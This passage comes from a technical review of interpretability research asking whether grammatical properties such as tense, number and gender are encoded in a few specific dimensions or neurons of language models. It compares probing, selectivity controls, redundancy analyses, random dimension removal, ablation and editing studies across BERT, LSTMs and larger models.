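Comparisons between classifiers were much less orderly. In almost half of the combinations, every ranking in its normal order beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking, whichever classifier used them. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of dimensions:

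- In some combinations, once there were enough dimensions, the Gaussian classifier with a random or reversed ranking was more accurate than the linear classifier with its own best ranking.
- In others, the linear classifier with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian classifier with its best ranking. The Gaussian classifier's accuracy levelled off early or even fell as it received more dimensions, sometimes to below the score for always guessing the most common value.

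Two researchers who each used one method throughout could therefore misjudge whose ranking was better. XLM-R, the other multilingual model in the study, showed the same patterns.

When the methods were crossed, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small numbers of dimensions, but worse for larger numbers. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian method's greedy search finds a good first few dimensions but becomes more likely to miss the best set as the set grows. It can also miss informative dimensions whose values are not normally distributed.

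### Control tasks and memorised words

With only 10 dimensions, the Gaussian classifier was significantly more accurate than the linear one for six of the seven rankings. Some of this advantage came from memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov measured memorisation using selectivity, which is the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this measure in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their control task for parts of speech gives each word type one of 45 tags at random, in roughly the same proportions as the real tags, and the word has that tag in every sentence. A probe can only guess the tags of words absent from its training data.

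Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity for several probes on the first layer of ELMo, the recurrent model from Durrani and colleagues' comparison:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, and it learns almost all the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe also memorises many of the random tags, though fewer than the nonlinear probe does.

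The choice of measure can also change which layer seems to encode information best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because that layer's vectors make words easier to identify.

Antverg and Belinkov found that, beyond a certain number of dimensions, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one in all 156 combinations. The Gaussian classifier can memorise more because it has more parameters. For 50 dimensions, it has 1,325 for each value of an attribute, while a linear classifier has 51. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, because categories such as pronouns and determiners contain few words, each of which occurs often. In most of the part-of-speech combinations, the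 Gaussian classifier did better even with a random or reversed ranking.

The counts of 10 and 35 dimensions come from this same Gaussian probe, so some of the information in those dimensions may be about word identity rather than grammar.

Researchers disagree about how much selectivity proves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The ideal probe for the control task therefore ignores context, which would make it a poor part-of-speech tagger.

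*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which prompts the language model for the label, scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that vectors cannot contain information about random tags. If a vector identifies its word, it contains everything needed to look up the word's tag, whether the tag is real or random.

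*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This measure reflects both the final accuracy and how hard the task is to learn. The paper applies it to a nonlinear probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, and reports that the measure does not need the tuning that made their probes selective.

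Control tasks are still common, but the control has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from different points in a model's written reasoning. The likely shortcut is a state's position in the chain, so one of its controls assigns random labels to positions instead of words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Even if that is right, high selectivity is evidence only about the dimensions that the probe received, and the remaining dimensions may encode the property too.

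### How far the rankings agree

If an attribute were encoded in a few particular dimensions, different ranking methods should find the same ones. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 dimensions from each ranking. Two random sets of 100 dimensions out of 768 would share $100 \times 100 / 768 \approx 13$ on average, and three would share fewer than two.

For every combination, the three rankings shared more dimensions than three random sets would be expected to share. The linear and Probeless rankings usually agreed most. All three methods therefore rank a core set of dimensions as informative, but which other dimensions are chosen depends on the method.

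The method also affects whether languages seem to share dimensions. In layer 7, the Probeless rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and in French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions. The linear rankings overlapped less across languages, and the Gaussian ones hardly at all. Greedy search may be the cause, since when several dimensions are similar, it can pick a different one in each language. Probeless scores each dimension separately, so it ranks all the similar ones highly.

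The languages could share less grammar than the 70 shared dimensions suggest. Probeless tends to rank dimensions with large values highly, and these may be the same in every language. In XLM-R, the Probeless rankings overlapped at least as much as expected by chance for every pair of combinations, including pairs with different attributes. Antverg and Belinkov infer that some dimensions encode several attributes. Differences in scale between dimensions could also produce this overlap, and dividing each gap by the dimension's standard deviation would help distinguish the two explanations.

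### Changing the selected dimensions

Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the dimensions that each ranking selects. They ran unmasked sentences through the first layers of the model and edited the vectors of all words with the attribute. The remaining layers then processed the edited vectors, and the model predicted a word at each position.

An edit to tense should change "makes" into "made". If it produced "make" or "prepared" instead, it would have affected something else. Antverg and Belinkov therefore recorded both the share of predictions that were wrong and the share that had the correct dictionary form but the wrong value of the edited attribute. They used software to identify forms and values, which limited these experiments to English, Spanish and French.

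Setting dimensions to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most combinations, zeroing about 400 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the output. With more dimensions zeroed, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and eventually punctuation. It rarely produced another form of the right word.

Their other edit, which they call translation, moves a word's vector from its present value $z$ towards another value $z'$. For each selected dimension $i$, the new value is

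$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i \left( q(z')_i - q(z)_i \right)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ decreases from 8 for the top-ranked dimension to 0 for the lowest-ranked one selected. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless dimensions made 49% of predictions wrong, and in 37% the word was right but its gender was wrong. The corresponding figures for zeroing the same 50 dimensions were 1% and 0%.

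As they translated more dimensions, the share of right words with the wrong value rose and then levelled off. The table shows this share for layer 12 of multilingual BERT and, in brackets, the number of dimensions at which it levelled off.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
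| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish tense | 31% (130) | 18% (70) | 33% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French tense | 14% (150) | 7% (110) | 15% (90) |
| French gender | 14% (170) | 6% (140) | 20% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for probing with few dimensions, and Probeless was usually the weakest. But Gaussian has the lowest figure in seven of the eight rows, and Probeless has the highest in seven. This is the main evidence that the dimensions most useful for probing an attribute are not the ones the model relies on most.

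The two kinds of dimension still overlap. Under all three rankings, translating the top dimensions changed the output far more than translating random ones did, and translating the lowest-ranked dimensions had no effect.

However, the comparison favours Probeless. The edit moves each dimension in proportion to the gap between its averages, and Probeless ranks dimensions by that same gap, so it tends to produce the largest edit for a given number of dimensions. Some of its lead may come from this larger edit, which would also help explain why it caused the most errors of other kinds. A fairer test would use edits of the same total size for every ranking.

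Probeless's lead also depends on the model. In XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless overall and much better for English tense in layer 7 (34% versus 9%). In models trained on a single language, edits generally worked better and needed fewer dimensions. For number in layer 2 of a French model, all three rankings reached about 50% with only ten dimensions.

A coefficient of 8 moves the top dimension by eight times the difference between the two averages, which puts it well outside its usual range. An edit of that size can show that later layers respond to a dimension, but not how much they depend on it when processing ordinary text.

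### Redundant dimensions

BERT can lose hundreds of dimensions without changing its output, which suggests that many of them duplicate one another. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues looked for such duplicates in BERT and XLNet in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). They recorded the values of all 9,984 dimensions of each model for about 44,000 words, then calculated the correlation $\rho$ between every pair of dimensions. They grouped dimensions whose distance, $1 - |\rho|$, was small, and kept one at random from each group.

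With 85% of BERT's dimensions removed, classifiers trained on the rest were on average as accurate as before. For XLNet, the figure was 92%.

These percentages may overstate the redundancy within a single layer. The remaining 15% of BERT's dimensions is about 1,500, twice the width of a layer. With a stricter threshold, about 95% of the groups contained only dimensions from the same layer or neighbouring ones, as expected when each layer adds to the same residual stream. The threshold behind the 85% figure was also loose, allowing an average distance of about 0.7, or a correlation of only 0.3, so many of the grouped dimensions were far from being copies.

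Dalvi and colleagues also used a linear ranking to find a small set of dimensions for each task that kept at least 97% of the full accuracy. For BERT, the set had 290 dimensions for tagging parts of speech, 750 for marking short phrases, and only 10 for judging whether two questions mean the same thing. But they had already fine-tuned the model on the question task, so its vectors had been trained to contain the answer.

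They extracted only one such set for each task, because trying every possible set is infeasible. They describe the leftover dimensions as redundant or irrelevant, but the two words have different implications for localisation. If the leftover dimensions are irrelevant, the property is localised in the set, whereas if they are redundant, the property is also encoded elsewhere and the set is just one of many that would have worked.

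The evidence suggests that grammatical information is quite redundant across dimensions. The lowest-ranked dimensions in the 2018 study by Dalvi and colleagues and the random sets drawn by Stańczak and colleagues both retained much of it. A direct test would remove the selected dimensions, search again among the rest, and count how many separate sets reach the same score.

### Removing half the dimensions at random

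Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, removed dimensions at random instead of selecting which to keep. They tested six text encoders, which are models trained to represent a whole text as one vector, on 14 retrieval and 12 classification datasets. Removing a random half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10%. Ten different random halves gave similar results, as did removing the last half of the vector. One encoder, E5-Mistral, kept 90% of its performance without the last 90% of its 4,096 dimensions.

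If these tasks depended on a few particular dimensions, some random halves would have missed most of them and done much worse than others. The differences between halves were small, which suggests that the information is spread across many dimensions, although averaging over a dozen datasets also smooths out differences.

Randomly removing dimensions does little harm to retrieval because the similarity score a search engine uses to compare two texts adds up one term for each dimension. A random half of the dimensions gives a random sample of those terms, which usually produces about the same ranking of documents. The sample would be unreliable only if a few dimensions contributed most of the total.

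Takeshita and colleagues considered three other explanations, none of which fitted their results well. The first two were that the vectors occupy only a narrow region of the space and that the dimensions are correlated. They tested both by saving copies of two models during training. As training went on, the vectors spread out and the correlations weakened, but removing half of the dimensions still did little harm. However, both changes were small in the T5 model, whose average correlation fell only from about 0.095 to 0.09, so this is weak evidence against either explanation. The third was that performance depends mostly on a few outlier dimensions with extreme values, but removing them did no more harm than removing other dimensions.

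Their own explanation is that many dimensions harm performance. When they removed one dimension at a time, performance often rose. In E5-large, it rose for 430 of 1,024 dimensions on the classification tasks, but the changes were mostly a few hundredths of a percentage point. If a single dimension hardly matters, noise alone will make its removal raise the score about as often as lower it. The evidence would be stronger if the same dimensions also harmed performance on new data.

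In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) favour the explanation that the vectors occupy only a small part of the space. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of several models, which is roughly the number of independent ways the vectors vary. For 10,000 Wikipedia texts, it was about 18 for BERT's averaged word vectors. For larger encoders, it was lower with prompts for classification and clustering than with prompts for retrieval. Shortening the vectors also reduced performance least on classification and clustering.

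Matryoshka Representation Learning concentrates information in chosen dimensions by training an encoder so that, for example, its first 64, 128 or 256 dimensions work well alone. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of encoders that differed only in whether they used this method. The first dimensions of the Matryoshka encoders varied much more than those of the ordinary ones. Yet the ordinary encoders did as well or better until about 80% of the vector was removed, so the advantage of favouring certain dimensions in training appeared only when most of the vector was removed.

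Halving the vectors can hurt performance. In the 2025 study, Takeshita and colleagues also removed half of the final hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the models predict the next word. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 1%. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, the scores hardly changed, but this may not show that the models could still do the task. Both models scored exactly 50.07% whichever half was removed, and a model that never gave an answer would score about the same, because about half of the test's questions have no answer in the text.

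### Why many small sets can each suffice

A small set of dimensions can be sufficient without being the only sufficient set. The simplest case is when several dimensions are nearly identical, so any one of them can replace the others.

A subset of dimensions can also be enough for accurate classification when every dimension carries only a weak signal. Suppose that tense is spread evenly over 768 dimensions with equal, independent noise, and that the past and present averages are 8 standard deviations apart. Any 192 dimensions then hold a quarter of the squared distance, so the averages are 4 standard deviations apart in those dimensions, and a classifier using only them reaches 97.7% accuracy. The vector therefore contains four separate sets of 192 that work equally well, although no dimension is more informative than any other.

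A low intrinsic dimension makes even smaller sets possible. If all the vectors lay exactly in a flat 20-dimensional subspace, almost any 20 coordinates would determine the other 748, so a researcher could pick 20 at random and recover every linguistic property in the full vector. Real vectors are noisy, and those with a low intrinsic dimension may lie on a curved surface, so we can't expect 18 random coordinates of BERT to be enough. But the more the dimensions vary together, the less we learn from finding a property in one small set.

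In an extreme case, Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only the first two of the 3,584 dimensions of a text encoder called gte-Qwen2 and got an average classification score of 76.34, compared with 75.69 for all 1,024 dimensions of E5-large. They had not selected those two dimensions for any property, and random dimensions gave similar results. The prompt given to gte-Qwen2 specifies the kind of classification, and the relevant information then appears to be present in almost every dimension. A search for the smallest sufficient set would stop after one or two dimensions, making the property look highly focal when it is about as dispersed as it could be.

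These results show that the size of the smallest sufficient set of dimensions cannot establish whether a property is dispersed. They do not show that tense or gender is equally dispersed in BERT, because the encoders and tasks concern the topic or sentiment of whole texts.

### Concentration by chance

Selecting dimensions can make a property look partly focal even without near-copies. The following calculation illustrates this and does not come from any of the studies.

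If the direction separating past from present tense in a 768-dimensional model were completely random, its components along the axes would behave like 768 independent draws from a normal distribution, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. A few components would be much larger than the rest. On average, the ten largest would account for about 10% of the squared length, eight times their share if all components were the same size, and the 35 largest for about 26%.

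Suppose, as in the earlier example of the two tenses, that the averages are 4 standard deviations apart and the noise is equal and independent on every axis. If the selected dimensions hold a share $s$ of the squared distance between the averages, the best classifier using only those dimensions has accuracy $\Phi(2\sqrt{s})$.

| Vector width | Dimensions selected | Share of squared length | Accuracy, random direction | Accuracy, even spread |
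|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 10 | 10% | 74% | 59% |
| 768 | 35 | 26% | 85% | 67% |
| 300 | 10 | 21% | 82% | 64% |
| Either | All | 100% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

A probe using 35 of the 768 dimensions gets 85% of the verbs right, although nothing in the model gives those axes a special role. The fair baseline for a selected set of dimensions is therefore a random direction, not information spread evenly across all dimensions.

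By the same calculation, a random direction looks more focal in fastText than in BERT, because ten dimensions are a larger share of fastText's 300 than of BERT's 768. Some of fastText's apparent concentration may therefore come from its shorter vectors.

The distance between the averages also matters. If they are 8 standard deviations apart instead of 4, the top 35 of 768 dimensions reach 98%. A property that is very easy to predict can look focal for that reason alone.

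Chance is unlikely to explain all of these results. With a distance of 4 standard deviations, the calculated accuracy keeps rising well beyond 35 dimensions and takes about 95 to reach 92%. The curves of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues flattened much earlier, although their Gaussian probe also handled large sets of dimensions poorly. For tense, Karwa and Singh reached 99.8% accuracy with all of BERT's dimensions and needed only 11 to reach 95% of that figure. By the same calculation, a random direction with that full accuracy would need about 47. This suggests some real concentration, if the assumption about noise is roughly right.

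But that assumption is unrealistic because real noise is correlated across dimensions and larger in some than in others. Small sets can therefore do better or worse than the table implies. When the same noise affects many dimensions, a few of them may be enough to cancel it, or recovering the signal may take a large set.

A rotated control, like the one Bau and colleagues used for image networks, would require no assumption about noise, because rotating the real vectors keeps their noise. The researcher would repeat the same search on many random rotations of the vectors. If the search consistently needs fewer dimensions on the original axes than on the rotated ones, the difference must come from the axes.

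## Whether the model uses the dimensions: ablation and editing

A probe measures what a model's vectors contain, but Antverg and Belinkov found that the dimensions most useful to a probe are not always the ones the model relies on. To test whether a model uses a few dimensions, a researcher changes only their values while the model runs and measures how the predictions change. *Ablation* sets the dimensions to zero or to their average values, and *editing* sets them to values chosen to produce a particular output.

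Suppose that zeroing 50 units lowers a model's accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 95% to 70%. The units may have nothing to do with agreement, because losing any 50 might do the same. The researcher therefore also zeroes random sets of 50. Even if those do less harm, the selected units could be important for everything the model does, so the researcher needs to test unrelated tasks too. The choice of zero or another replacement value also matters, because a value that a unit never takes in normal use can disrupt later layers whatever the unit's function.

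### Zero, the average or a swapped value

To see the difference, suppose a unit has a value of 5 after singular subjects and 7 after plural ones, and the model picks a plural verb when the value is above 6.

| Replacement | Value after a singular subject | Value after a plural subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 50% (always singular) |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 50% (guessing) |
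| Value from the other number | 7 | 5 | 0% |

Zeroing the unit gives the model a stronger signal for "singular" than any real sentence does, so it is not a neutral way to remove information about grammatical number. Zeroing can also do damage when a unit carries no such information. If a unit's value is always 50, later layers may depend on that constant, and zeroing the unit would then disrupt them, whereas setting it to its average would change nothing.

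Using the average causes a milder version of the same problem, because no sentence in the example produces a 6. Using the value from a matched sentence avoids this, at least for each unit taken separately, but it pushes the model towards the wrong answer, so it causes larger losses than removing the information.

### Two units that carry number in an LSTM

The first detailed results came from recurrent networks. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. After "the boy near the cars", the model should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", even though the nearest noun is plural. To test this, they generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence structure and noun number.

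They then zeroed each of the 1,300 units in turn. Only zeroing either unit 776 or unit 988 consistently lowered accuracy to around chance on the hard sentences, where the two nouns differ in number. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than 10 points.

| Sentence type | All units | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
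| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | little change | little change |
| the boy greets | 100% | little change | little change |

Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. Each unit therefore serves as a control for the other, since general damage to the model would not produce this pattern. On a test set of real sentences, zeroing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Zeroing the singular unit had no similar effect there, and its role was visible only on sentences built to test for it.

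The model still handled simple sentences after losing either unit because other units also encode number. Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units in the second layer that favour singular or plural verbs, but these track the number of the most recent noun. They favour the correct verb in "the boy greets" but the wrong one when "cars" comes between the subject and the verb. Zeroing all ten lowered accuracy on the simple sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten did (1,000 sets were tested). Testing only simple sentences, one unit at a time, would have revealed no unit that mattered for number.

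### The syntax unit

A number unit has to hold the subject's number until the verb, unchanged by "cars". Under the LSTM's update rule, this means its forget gate has to stay near 1 and its input gate near 0. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure and thereby control these gates.

They trained a linear regression to predict how many phrases are still open at each word, and selected the units with unusually large weights. Because large weights can be misleading, they also set these units to zero all at once. On most of the sentence sets with an intervening noun, accuracy fell significantly more than when they zeroed random sets of the same number of units.

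The activation of one of these units, number 1150, rises at the subject, stays high until the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb intervenes, and then drops sharply. The unit has strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units (8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average connection) and strong negative connections to their input gates (16.2 and 7.2 below). While unit 1150 is active, it therefore makes the number units hold their values and block new ones. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), a follow-up, relies on the same account.

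The connection weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on ablation, because they show how the units work. The main findings also held in models trained from other random starting points. But LSTM cells have a privileged basis, so the result does not apply to the dimensions of a transformer's residual stream.

### Translation neurons that recur across models

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Anthony Bau, Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues selected units without using grammatical labels. They reasoned that if a unit does something important, separately trained models should have a similar one.

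They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Three models translated from English into each of five languages, and three more simply copied English. One of their rankings scores unit $i$ of model $m$ by its strongest correlation with any unit $j$ of any other model $m'$:

$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\ m' \neq m} \left|\rho\left(x_i^m, x_j^{m'}\right)\right|$$

In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 of 500 units lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 2 or 3. Units that recur are therefore important for translation, but not necessarily for grammar, because many of the top units tracked a word's position or identity.

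Some units followed grammar. One unit in an English–Arabic translation model tended to be positive for present-tense verbs and negative for past-tense ones. Its closest matches in the other translation models also predicted tense well, while models trained to copy their input had only weak matches. This suggests that the unit develops because translation requires choosing a tense in the target language.

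### Changing tense, number and gender

To choose units for the editing experiment, the team fitted a Gaussian mixture to each unit of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the English sentence. They kept the units that best predicted the property of the corresponding Spanish word, without using the ranking by recurrence. They then set these units to a new value at the English word and let the model translate. An edit succeeded if the Spanish word had the intended property.

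| Edit | Units changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

At the best settings for tense, the edits lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points, so they did not ruin the translation. Many of the failures were partial. When the team tried to change the present tense to the past, 42% of verbs were matched to a word in neither the present nor the past tense.

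Bau, Belinkov and colleagues suspect that number and gender are spread over more units than tense. But editing more than five units did not make gender easier to change, which suggests that missing some of the units was not the only problem.

Another possible explanation is Spanish grammar. A verb can change tense by changing its ending, but most nouns have a fixed gender, so to change the gender the model has to find another noun. In one example, feminine "partes" became masculine "partidos". Changing a noun's number is easier, but the article and adjective have to change with it. The low success rates may therefore reflect how much of the sentence has to change rather than how the model encodes the property.

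Like Antverg and Belinkov's edits, these also used extreme values, so they do not show how much the tense unit matters in ordinary translation. To put a verb in the present tense, the team set the unit to −20 for French and −50 for Chinese, although a standard LSTM unit's output always lies between −1 and 1.

### Swapping values in multilingual transformers

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* used only values that the model could have produced. It studied subject–verb agreement in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish, with multilingual BERT, a GPT-type model called XGLM, and several models trained on a single language. Its neurons are dimensions of the hidden states, not MLP neurons.

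For a prompt such as "The doctor near the cars", let $y$ be the probability of the plural verb divided by that of the singular verb. A model that gets agreement right has a $y$ below 1. The experimenters ran the same prompt with "doctors", recorded the value of one dimension, and inserted that value into the original run. The *natural indirect effect* is the average relative change in $y$:

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y_{\text{swapped}}}{y_{\text{original}}} - 1\right]$$

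If the swap raises $y$ from 0.20 to 0.25, the effect is 0.25. A positive effect means the dimension helps the model choose the correct form.

For each sentence structure, the study took the 30 dimensions with the largest effects. Different structures shared many of these dimensions. As a control for general damage, the study repeated the procedure with common word pairs, such as "police officer", and with plausible descriptions, such as "red apple". The top dimensions for these controls had almost no overlap with those for agreement.

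In every language, the effects followed one pattern across layers when the verb came right after the subject and another when other words came between them. The LSTM similarly had separate units for short and long distances.

Overlap between languages was significant for all structures in XGLM but for only a few in multilingual BERT. By contrast, Stańczak and colleagues used probes and found that many pairs of languages share dimensions for number in multilingual BERT. The two studies selected different numbers of dimensions from different layers, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

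### Sixty-seven syntactic phenomena in seven models

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues extended this work to larger models and many more kinds of syntax. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 English phenomena with 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, such as "The actresses stand" and "The actresses stands".

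They borrowed their method of selecting units, the *localiser*, from neuroscience, where researchers find a brain region by comparing its response to two kinds of input. They recorded every residual stream dimension at every layer on the last token of each sentence, took absolute values, and compared the two groups of sentences with Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{gram}} - \bar a_{\text{ungram}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{gram}}^2/n_{\text{gram}} + s_{\text{ungram}}^2/n_{\text{ungram}}}}$$

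Here $\bar a$ is the average absolute value in a group, $s^2$ its variance and $n$ the number of sentences. The team kept the 1% of units with the highest $t$. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 1,600 dimensions, this is 768 units.

Selecting units separately on two halves of the pairs gave sets that overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. Randomly labelling grammatical sentences as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" gave an overlap of only 1.03%, about what chance would give. The selected units therefore respond to the contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, rather than just having unusual values on any text.

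The team then disabled the units they had selected using one half of the pairs and tested the model on the other half. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Units changed | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The first two rows are good evidence that the selected units matter more than others. In the third row, most of the damage is general. The models behind these averages also differed widely. The drop from zeroing 1% of units was 20.9 points in Gemma, 12.7 in Mistral and only 0.8 in DeepSeek, and it averaged 4.7 in the other four models.

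In the last row, replacing the values of random units did nearly as much damage as replacing those of selected units. This appears to count against the method, but the check does not establish what would happen if each unit were set to its own typical value, because it used a single average over all units and layers. In five of the models this average is almost zero, so the procedure barely differs from zeroing. The extra damage from random units probably comes mainly from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma.

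### Agreement as a category

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no units that ranked in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. This suggests that the models lack all-purpose syntax units, which would appear for most phenomena. Most of BLiMP's categories, which follow linguistic theory, did not correspond to a common set of units either.

Agreement was the exception. Phenomena involving agreement between determiners and nouns ("these boys") shared 69% of their units. The figure was 40% for agreement between subjects and verbs, and 23% for agreement between reflexive pronouns and the nouns they refer to. Phenomena from different categories of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, while agreement and other phenomena shared 6% to 8%.

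Some of this overlap may arise because the units respond to unexpected words rather than to grammar. The team also replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd but left them grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, which is less than the overlap among types of agreement but more than the overlap between agreement and other syntax.

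In Gemma, English agreement units overlapped by 10% with Russian ones and by 2% with Chinese ones. To test whether language similarity explains this difference, the team compared subject–verb agreement units across 57 languages, using published databases to measure how similar each pair's syntax is. Across 1,586 pairs, languages with more similar syntax shared more units. In a wider set of 90 languages, overlap ranged from zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton to 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Languages with similar syntax often also share vocabulary and word endings, and the comparison does not separate these influences. It is also based on which units respond, not on the effects of ablating them.

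### Testing unrelated tasks

Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured damage on the phenomenon they had used to select the units. Their random control rules out that any 1% of units would do as much harm, but the selected units could still be important for everything the model does. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested this second possibility in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

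The study used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers. For example, "The key on the table" requires "is" and "The keys on the table" requires "are". The units studied are MLP neurons, not dimensions of the residual stream.

Swapping the value of each of more than a million neurons in turn would take too long, so the team estimated the effects with *attribution patching*:

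$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

The first factor is the difference in neuron $i$'s value between the two prompts. The second is the rate at which the model's preference for the correct answer, $\mathcal{L}$, changes with that value. If a neuron's value goes from 3 to 1 and the rate is 0.5, its estimated contribution is 1. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and affects the answer.

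For each task, the team took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then ran each of the other tasks with those neurons set to their values from that task's alternative prompt.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
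| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Across all domains, the average drop was 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points between domains. The language results are the strongest evidence in this literature that the damage is not general.

Swapping could make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a neuron is essential for arithmetic but has the same value in both versions of a problem, swapping that value changes nothing. Zeroing or averaging would reveal the neuron's role, and Han and colleagues tried both in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Disabling its language neurons lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 points with swapped values, 8.5 with zeros and 6.2 with averages. The neurons looked specialised with all three methods, since the loss in other domains was always below 1 point.

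These neurons are specific to language, but the study does not show that any of them are specific to one grammatical attribute. Five of the eight language tasks involve agreement, so much of the damage within the domain could come from agreement tasks that share neurons. Testing whether ablating number neurons leaves tense intact would require separate tasks for each attribute.

### When other units compensate

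An ablation that does little damage is hard to interpret. The units may be irrelevant, or others may do the same job, as the short-range number units did in the LSTM. Disabling more units at once reduces the chance of compensation, but it also increases general damage. Han and colleagues varied the number of swapped neurons in Qwen2.5-32B:

| Neurons swapped | Accuracy drop within the domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
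|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The top 0.1% of units are the most specialised, but the model uses others too, since ablating larger sets did much more damage within the domain. Compensation by other units might also explain why ablation had so little effect in DeepSeek. This could be tested directly by disabling the first set of units, rerunning the selection on the damaged model, and checking whether new units have taken over.

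DeepSeek could also encode syntax along directions that do not match its axes, a possibility that Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge for all their models. Comparing the selected units with random ones cannot test this, because random units are also individual axes. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues compared units with directions, using a method that finds the weighted combinations of units most strongly shared between two models. Removing the top five directions lowered BLEU by about 15 points, roughly as much as zeroing the top 50 units.

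## Why the axes of an embedding could be arbitrary or special

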